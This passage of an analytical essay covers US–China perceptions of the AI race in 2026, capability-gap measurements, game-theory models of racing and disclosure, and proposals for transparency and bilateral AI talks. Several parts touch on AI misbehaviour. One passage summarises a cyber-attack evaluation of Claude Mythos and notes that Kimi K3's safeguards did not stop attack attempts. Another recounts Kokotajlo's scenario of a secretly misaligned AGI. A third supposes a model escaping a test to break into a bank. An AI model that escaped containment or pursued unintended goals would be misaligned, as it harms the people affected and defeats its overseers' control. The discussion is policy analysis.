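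In August, The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* cited unnamed people who said Chinese officials feared that someone could use Mythos as an offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China access to it for normal purposes. The same people said Beijing planned no immediate action against American developers and wanted "win-win" talks before the September summit, where the two governments agreed to an AI dialogue. China's foreign ministry declined to comment. Wu Xinbo, an academic at Fudan University, said on the record that Chinese people worried that American AI companies would share their customers' data with the US government or military.

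On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the journal of China's internet regulator. According to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), Chen wrote that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a point at which AI was making it much more efficient to find security flaws and develop malware. He listed this among six risks from AI and called it a serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure, but gave no example of an attack.

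### Was this threat inflation?

The best independent evidence about Mythos came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In April, AISI had Mythos attack a simulated company network, and the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same exercise, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But the network is small, nobody defends it, its designers built in a route for the attacker, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

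With ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly have been from about 7 to 65 per cent. If it was 30 per cent and the attempts were independent, an attacker who could try five times would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). On a real network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders.

Chen's statement about capability therefore did not go beyond the evidence. Anthropic had made much the same claim, and the British tests supported it. AISI's exercise did not test whether Mythos could shut down a well-defended power grid, so Chen would have inflated the threat if he had written that it could.

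By September, Mythos was less exceptional than it had been in April. UK AISI and CAISI reported in July that four publicly released closed models had completed the exercise, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had completed it in 1 of 10, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot planned to let anyone download K3, so a criminal targeting a Chinese hospital could get it more easily than Mythos. Both models Chen named were American, which suggests that he was worried about who controlled them as well as what they could do.

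There is much less evidence about how Americans meant to use these models. The officials in The Business Times described a possible use, not a plan. Amodei had given them some grounds for suspicion by calling the Chinese Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments and by proposing, in a 2024 essay, that allied democracies build AI quickly and deny rivals the chips to match it. But Anthropic was also fighting the US government in court over its refusal to let the military use its models without limits. A Chinese analyst who assumed Mythos was already a weapon of the American state would have had to explain that dispute, though he could have pointed to the June directive, which showed how easily Washington could overrule the company.

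Resentment at exclusion differs from fear, though it has a practical basis. Glasswing's partners could use Mythos to find flaws in their software before attackers did. Chinese users benefit when those partners repair shared software such as FFmpeg, but they get no such help with flaws in programs that only Chinese banks use. Others in China objected to American control of the technology in general. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who distrusted Anthropic and OpenAI and wanted the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone.

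Beijing seems to have assumed the worst about American intentions more than it exaggerated the threat from American technology. As far as outsiders can tell, its reaction had a limited effect on the race. The clearest attempt to match Mythos came from a company, 360 Security Technology, which unveiled two cybersecurity models in late June. The reports about the government describe tighter controls and preparations for a trade dispute, but no order to build AI faster.

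Chinese officials were worried by what Anthropic disclosed about Mythos's capabilities. If the company had said nothing, they would have worried less in April, at least until the news leaked. They could not find out how the US government might use the model, and more test results would not have helped.

### American alarm over DeepSeek and Kimi

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival the best American ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, DeepSeek claimed to have spent just $6 million on training, while American companies were spending tens of millions. The chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment. But the $6 million covered only a final training run and left out the earlier research.

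American politicians used the shock to argue for speed. Sacks said R1 showed that President Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Lawfare reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, telling the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and Hegseth was willing to risk falling short of that to keep up in the race.

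The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but still behind the leading American models.

The alarm returned on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, the British and American testers reported that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step cyber attack exercise on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test on flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the best models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none.

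Both results can be correct, because a model may be excellent at designing web pages and mediocre at breaking into browsers. But the headline was about America's overall lead in AI. On 29 July President Trump told reporters he did not want to restrict American companies so much that "all of a sudden, we come in second to China".

Other officials took K3 as evidence of theft. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of an Anthropic model. The House report in November contained much the same complaint about Chinese open-weight models in general.

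### How far behind are Chinese models?

In most published tests, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones in 2026. The size of the gap depends on which tests the evaluator chooses. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it found the model about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public, which DeepSeek could not have trained its model on.

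CAISI (2026) later assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between Chinese and American models, and its average is about seven months, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports.

| Who measured | Models | Tasks | Lag |
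|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | The same model | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, about June 2026 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open-weight models | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, in ChinaTalk | Leading Chinese models | General capability | About 7 months on average |

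The British figure had been six to ten months at the start of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills had narrowed. It may since have widened again. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported estimates of up to nine months, which are partly a forecast. The estimates were this high because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

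All these comparisons use released models. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because American companies hold their best models back for longer, while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out. That adjustment is the author's personal estimate.

News reports also give the gap as a percentage, which is easy to misread. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 per cent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent. Yet on the index that Tom's Hardware cited in November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model 65, a gap of 28 per cent. These figures come from different tests, and the percentage gap is small on any test where both models answer nearly everything correctly.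 In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on one set of mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent, but on hard cyber problems they scored 32 and 71 per cent.

American officials did not always exaggerate the numbers. Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", which is close to what the testers found. He concluded that "every month counts", but this does not follow from the figure alone. A lead of that size matters only if China could use a small gain to overtake, or if the leader gets something that the follower cannot get half a year later.

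Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down safely, and none of them had a clear answer. She thinks they add other Chinese strengths to the measured gap without checking whether those strengths matter. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful computing. She also finds that people mistake the Chinese government's stated ambitions for achievements. This resembles the missile gap, in which analysts gave too much weight to what Soviet factories could produce. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI.

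### Is China racing at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in 2025 that Americans had assumed, without showing, that China was racing to AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that the story of a race for global dominance began as "a fiction", and that many of its promoters stood to gain from it. He argued that the real race to AGI was between American companies.

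Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and that its leaders had not made it a national target. Government plans focused on spreading AI through the economy. The two saw no sign of a large state investment in an AGI project.

An article in Transformer updated the case to May 2026, but it is based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and its new five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The government had also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led sprint would require. The article also cites a New Yorker report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan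 Project". One official later concluded that this was a pitch for government money. If the report is accurate, Altman's claim is a clearer case of threat inflation than anything Chen wrote about Mythos.

A country's companies can compete to build AGI even if its government has no plan to do so. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although they spend far less than their American competitors. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", meaning a race between companies.

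China could also change its policy. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. China's shortage of chips is therefore more reassuring than its policy, just as Germany's shortage of materials was in 1942.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. His argument does not depend on what China intends. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that he and Altman both think democracies must build AGI before authoritarian states do.

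A ChinaTalk article questions whether China would keep its pace if America slowed down. It cites an estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies seem to have halved that lead by training on the output of American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have fewer new models to learn from. There is little evidence for these numbers, and Chinese laboratories might find more methods of their own if they had to.

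*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said it was very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules because the new American AI plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Others in China take the American effort less seriously. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, Chinese social media users mocked it as the "Great AI Bubble", according to The Straits Times' *When China laughs at the US' AI boom* (2026).

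American estimates of Chinese AI have been fairly accurate when testers could download and examine the models. If Beijing imposes the restrictions it reportedly discussed in July, testers will have fewer models to examine.

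## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer: the formal models

If Washington and Beijing could test each other's best AI systems, each would learn how close the other was. Several researchers have used game theory to study whether that would make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concluded that the danger grows as the rivals know more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that sharing information usually makes a race safer unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

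### A race that the highest score wins

In the 2013 model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

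A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 4, the strongest possible team's lead over the weakest is four times what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

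Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice. They consider three cases. With no information, teams do not even know their own capability. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with public information, each knows every team's. In the table, n is the number of teams, x is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the second-best team.

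| Information | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en, otherwise 0 |
| Private | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1, otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Public | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e, otherwise that plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

The first row comes from comparing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety. A cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is seε/μ. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one race in n that the team would have won anyway, so the loss is ε/n. The two are equal when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

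With private information, a capable team expects to win anyway, so it takes more care. A weak team takes more risks, because it will probably lose if it is careful.

With public information, the leader only needs to stop the second team from trying to overtake. If the leader chooses safety s, a team that is Δ behind can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore holds back as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e.

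### Why the order of private and public changes

The next table applies the formulas to two settings, each with two teams and then with five.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

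In the first row, capability matters a lot. With private information, any team with a capability of 2 or more takes full precautions, so a race is dangerous only if both teams are below 2. That happens in a quarter of races, and their average risk is one in three. With public information, the leader cuts safety whenever its lead is below 1. That happens in 44 per cent of races, and their average risk is about one in two. Public information is more dangerous here because the teams are more often within 1 of each other than both below 2.

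In the second row, cutting corners can make up for any lack of capability. With private information, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety of only two-thirds, because its rival might be just behind. Every race is risky, and the average risk is 0.56. With public information, a leader who is at least 0.5 ahead can take full precautions, which makes a quarter of races safe. The average risk in the other races is still 0.56. With two teams and enmity at 0.5, public information is more dangerous than private information once μ rises above about 1.67.

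Having no information is at least as safe as having private or public information in every row. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from learning something true, and conclude that "we'd be better off not knowing". In 2013 they could reasonably say that AI researchers were close to having no information, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. A company that tests its own models every week cannot return to that state, so the practical choice is between private and public information, and neither is always safer in the 2013 model. Armstrong and colleagues also warn in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

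Going from two teams to five also raises the risk in every column of the table. With private information and a high μ, though, extra teams can make a race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be weak. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and others, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

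### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In the 2013 model, a team with a score of 2.01 always beats a team with 2.00. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a chance of winning, in a race between two states:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is the race's decisiveness, or how likely a small lead is to win. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time. If m is 6, it wins 65 per cent of the time, and if m is 50, more than 99 per cent. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one in the 2013 model.

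Luck makes cutting corners less attractive, especially for rivals who know they are equally capable. In the 2013 model, two such teams abandon safety altogether because the smallest advantage wins. In the newer model, their safety level is 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. When e is 0.9, safety is 0.37 if m is 6, and complete if m is about 2.2 or less.

Disclosure then leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart in capability, but to cut their precautions to get ahead if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the overall risk for μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9. Private information was more dangerous than public information when decisiveness was below about 6, and less dangerous above that. As decisiveness falls, states that know they are level quickly become more careful. States with private information change more slowly, because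 much of their danger comes from weak competitors, which still have reason to take risks.

This example is weaker evidence for the danger of disclosure than it appears. The 2013 formulas describe a race that the leader is certain to win, and at the same μ and enmity they give a risk of about 0.49 whether information is private or public. The extra danger from disclosure must therefore almost disappear again when m is very large, though it would persist if μ were higher.

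Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as researchers learn what works, so they favour disclosure early on and privacy near the end. This advice is difficult to follow because, as they admit, decisiveness is hard to measure. They suggest judging it by how certain the participants sound, but AI executives, who sound very certain, also have an incentive to impress investors.

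They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance by testing an unsafe system before the race is over, each state benefits less from its own care and so takes less. The risk rises whatever the states know about each other. This version seems closer to AI, where several companies run powerful models at once.

In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cited AI laboratories as evidence against the 2013 model, because the laboratories regularly published results about their capabilities but still invested significantly in safety. The leading companies have since become more secretive about their methods, which makes the example weaker. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also advise readers not to change their minds too much because of any single model, including their own.

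### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to four cases, sorted by whether the rivals' capabilities were public and how far apart the rivals were. In each case, one state was behind or thought it was, and the table shows how much risk they think that state took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low: South Africa's nuclear weapons | High: the race for intercontinental missiles |
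| Public information | High: the space race | Low: the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

They say the United States built missiles quickly in the late 1950s because it believed it was far behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented this by credibly revealing its capabilities. The United States did hold that belief, but the example does not fit the model well. The model concerns a weak state that knows it is weak, whereas the United States was ahead and wrongly thought it was behind. It also built most of its missiles after discovering the mistake. Finally, the danger in the model is carelessness, and the number of missiles is little evidence of how carefully either side developed them.

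The space race is a better example of disclosure speeding up a competitor. President Eisenhower made the American satellite programme urgent only after Sputnik, and the first American satellite followed four months later. That is evidence of haste but not of much danger, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less risky than the others. Sputnik also helped cause the missile scare, so it contributed to both an example of public information and an example of private information.

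South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals to build their own. But if those rivals were the two superpowers, the capability gap was enormous, and the model predicts high risk in such a case. If they were neighbouring countries, none of them was in the race.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states reveal their nuclear activities and do not try to build weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to a capability gap so wide and well known that racing would be futile. They also mention that members receive nuclear technology in return, and that a state that broke the treaty to build weapons would risk international retaliation. Either of these could explain the restraint without the model. The four cases illustrate the theory but do little to test it.

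### What happens when a rival is wrong

In both models, a team may not know its rival's capability, but it always knows the true range of possible capabilities and how likely each one is. A strong rival may surprise it, but it does not habitually overestimate rivals the way the American missile analysts did. Because neither model includes threat inflation, neither can show how much safer a race would be if teams corrected it.

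The following example is not in either paper, but it uses the 2013 rule for public information. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.8. If the leader knows this, it chooses a safety of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If it wrongly believes the gap is 0.3, it chooses a safety of 0.3, and the risk is 70 per cent. The leader would have won either way, so it gains nothing from the extra risk. Telling it the true gap would reduce the risk by 50 percentage points, far more than any difference between private and public information in the table of risks above.

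Correcting the opposite mistake could make the race more dangerous. Suppose the leader is only 0.3 ahead but thinks it is 0.8 ahead, and again chooses a safety of 0.8. A rival who knows the truth can cut its own safety to just under 0.5 and win, with a disaster risk of about 50 per cent. The leader would want to know how close the rival is, but it would then choose a safety of 0.3 and win with a disaster risk of 70 per cent.

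With private information, the effect of exaggerating a rival's capability depends on the form of the exaggeration. In a two-team race with an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety of 0.5 if it thinks its rival's capability could be anywhere between 0 and 2. Raising the top of that range to 4 doesn't change its choice, because most of the added rivals are too strong to beat by reducing safety. But if the team keeps the top at 2, wrongly rules out any rival below 0.5, and expects the rival to follow the model's usual rule, it chooses 0.375, because it no longer considers the weak rivals it could have beaten safely. Exaggeration therefore does the most harm when it makes a less capable rival seem equally capable.

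A team that is behind and overrates the leader might give up or race harder. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that both can happen. If the laggard is weak or the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. An inflated estimate of the leader could therefore persuade a hostile laggard that the race is hopeless, and it would then take fewer risks. Khrushchev seems to have hoped for something like this when he exaggerated his missile force, but the United States raced harder.

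Experiments give some support to the more worrying answer. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states its result. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round, for nine rounds on average. Unsafe development always earns more in that round but raises the chance that the company will lose everything it has won. Only that company bears the loss, whereas a disaster in the formal models hurts everybody, so players might behave differently if they could ruin their rivals too.

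### Does the danger depend on a single winner?

Public information is harmful in the 2013 model because a tiny lead turns certain defeat into certain victory, so two teams that know they are level will give up all their safety to get one. When teams don't know each other's capability, a small cut in safety only slightly raises their chance of winning, which gives them less reason to make it. The information hazard may therefore be a product of how the model sets the prize. In real AI development, nobody can be sure who will win, and second place may still be valuable, since a company that launches a comparable model six months late can still find customers.

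This is a good objection to using the 2013 result as a general argument for secrecy. It does less damage to the model itself, which already gives the loser of a safe race a second prize of 1 − e. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the second prize explicit by giving the loser 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and also lets luck affect who wins. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people who favour racing may overestimate what the winner gains. If they do, the right value of e or W is lower than they suppose.

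The size of the prize makes a large difference. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with decisiveness at 6, lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the safety of two evenly matched states from 0.37 to complete safety. But the jump would return if a slightly better AI could improve its successors so quickly that no rival ever caught up. People who expect that have some reason to worry about disclosure between close rivals, though for everyone else the formal case against disclosure is weak.

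### Rivals who can respond

Both models also leave out time. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can slow down on condition that a rival does the same. Information is more useful in models where rivals can react to each other.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Every advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, neither advances beyond a certain point. If they take too long to find out, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

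More transparency does not always help in that model. When firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, faster news means a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. More transparency can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, although still more restores it.

Two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled firms that can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by moving no faster than safety research. But each firm deploys new capabilities only after a fixed delay, and its rival can't see them until then. A firm that breaks the arrangement can therefore race unseen during the delay and build a lasting lead before its rival responds.

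Whether restraint survives depends on the delay and the danger. One of the paper's examples sets profit growth, discounting and the speed of safety research. If those figures are kept but the disaster rate is a constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the results are:

| Disaster rate | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None, because racing always pays |
| 0.6 | 0.09 units of time |
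| 0.9 | 0.61 units of time |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

The units are arbitrary, but between 0.5 and 1, a shorter delay can make restraint possible, and firms that face a greater danger can tolerate a longer one. Companies are thought to hold new capabilities back for three to nine months, so the delay is a real obstacle. Openness makes restraint possible in this model but does not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium at every delay. The firms in the model also start level and agree on how dangerous the technology is, unlike real AI companies.

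Rivals may also know each other's capabilities and still fear each other's intentions, which test scores would not reveal. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state may gain a decisive advantage from AI, and its rival does not know whether that state would use the advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty.

A rough estimate of the gap between rivals may be enough for some agreements. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact does not require perfect monitoring. But when being first is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small, so a laggard that badly overestimates the leader's capability might reject a pact that would have worked.

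## Proposals for making AI projects more transparent

Rivals will estimate each other's AI better only if somebody gives them reliable information. Proposals for openness differ in what a project would reveal and to whom. A company could publish its test scores but not its training methods, or let in an outside evaluator but not a Chinese official.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals would probably do good. But openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrived, and the winner might then have no time for safety measures that slowed it down. For example, a company that is a year ahead can spend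 six months on extra tests and still finish first, but not if its publications have cut its lead to three months.

Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. He found the long-term effects harder to judge, partly because people alive today have more to gain from getting advanced AI soon, while future generations have more reason to want it developed safely.

### Telling the public what the best models can do

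Daniel Kokotajlo used to share much of Bostrom's worry. He thought openness would produce an intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AI to seize power. In his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, he says he has changed his mind and now thinks rivals will race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless" of what a company announces. His argument, like Bohr's for telling Stalin about the atomic bomb, partly assumes that the rival will find out anyway.

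Kokotajlo's main objection to secrecy is that too few people would be checking the AI. He expects a company that builds AGI to hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems. A few dozen employees would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. They would consult few outside experts, because each one might leak. He thinks the company would tell the president early, so that the president would see any later whistleblower as a traitor.

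He thinks the most likely result is an AI with goals its owners did not intend, and owners who wrongly believe it is safe. If the AI did obey them, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret. Once its models reached certain test scores, a company would have to publish its internal models' best results. It would also publish a "safety case", a written argument that its systems do not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it online without asking permission. He would still keep model weights away from terrorists. He is more confident in the general argument than in these particular policies.

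Publishing internal scores would correct the mistaken belief that a company's products show the best it can do, but competitors would also learn from the scores that a new capability is possible. Publishing a safety case, which is an argument that a model is safe, would reveal much less, because such an argument rarely helps anyone build a better model.

Kokotajlo's claim that rivals are already racing as fast as they can is doubtful for the Chinese government, which by May 2026 had not made AGI a national target or pooled the country's computing power. It could go much faster if an American announcement alarmed it, as Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement alarmed Stalin. However, the Chinese government is not known to have ordered a speed-up in response to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos.

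The claim is weaker still for competing companies. American AI companies probably do not spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they may learn something new from a published score or an employee's post. This information could point them towards a promising line of research or help them persuade investors to fund it. If a competitor then caught up, the leader would have less time for safety work.

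Investors and people in the industry may already know roughly what is going on, but the public often does not, and legislators can dismiss rumours of a breakthrough as hype. Published results would give both better grounds to demand caution. Openness could also slow the industry down, because companies would spend less on discoveries they could not keep to themselves. Disclosure will make companies more careful only if this outside pressure outweighs the extra competition it creates, and there is little evidence on either.

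### Letting outsiders test unreleased models

A company can exaggerate its own scores, so Kokotajlo would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model the company uses internally. He thinks this could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into studying the models and checking the safety cases, although the company would still make the decisions.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

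The two proposals carry different risks of leaks. Suppose each outsider has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of passing something useful to a rival. With 10,000 researchers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will do so in a given year. With 20 embedded evaluators, the chance is 0.2 per cent. But a leak from an evaluator could do more damage, because an evaluator inside the company might see how it trains its models, while a researcher with remote access would see only the models' answers.

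Evaluators could correct overestimates of a company's AI by finding that a model is less capable than its maker claims, and underestimates by finding a much better model that the company has not announced. Finding no such model would also be useful, provided the evaluators could search widely enough.

A rival state would learn this only if the evaluators could publish their findings, and it would also have to believe them. Chinese officials have little reason to trust an evaluator whom an American company chose and could silence. The pledges are therefore likely to do more for the American public than for relations with China.

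### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun with talks. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a discussion of AI during trade negotiations in New York, according to a state television report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue within the trade talks. American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that this channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

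Later in September, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

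The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, has warned that either the United States or China could misread a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. A quick call from Washington might calm Chinese officials, but a government that had attacked the bank on purpose would say the same thing. To convince them, the Americans might have to hand over records of the test, which would show how their controls failed and what the model could do.

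Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could correct some mistaken estimates without either country handing over a model. CAISI and DeepSeek used different tests, and their estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 was behind differed by about six months. If the two countries agreed on tests, they would have less reason to disagree about the gap.

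Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said in September that the next round of the dialogue would take place in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of their talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported around 21 November that the two governments had confirmed a separate AI session for the 27th. On 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether officials met on the 27th.

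After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both keep the promise, neither will learn from it how good the other's AI is.

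### Declaring training runs to a rival

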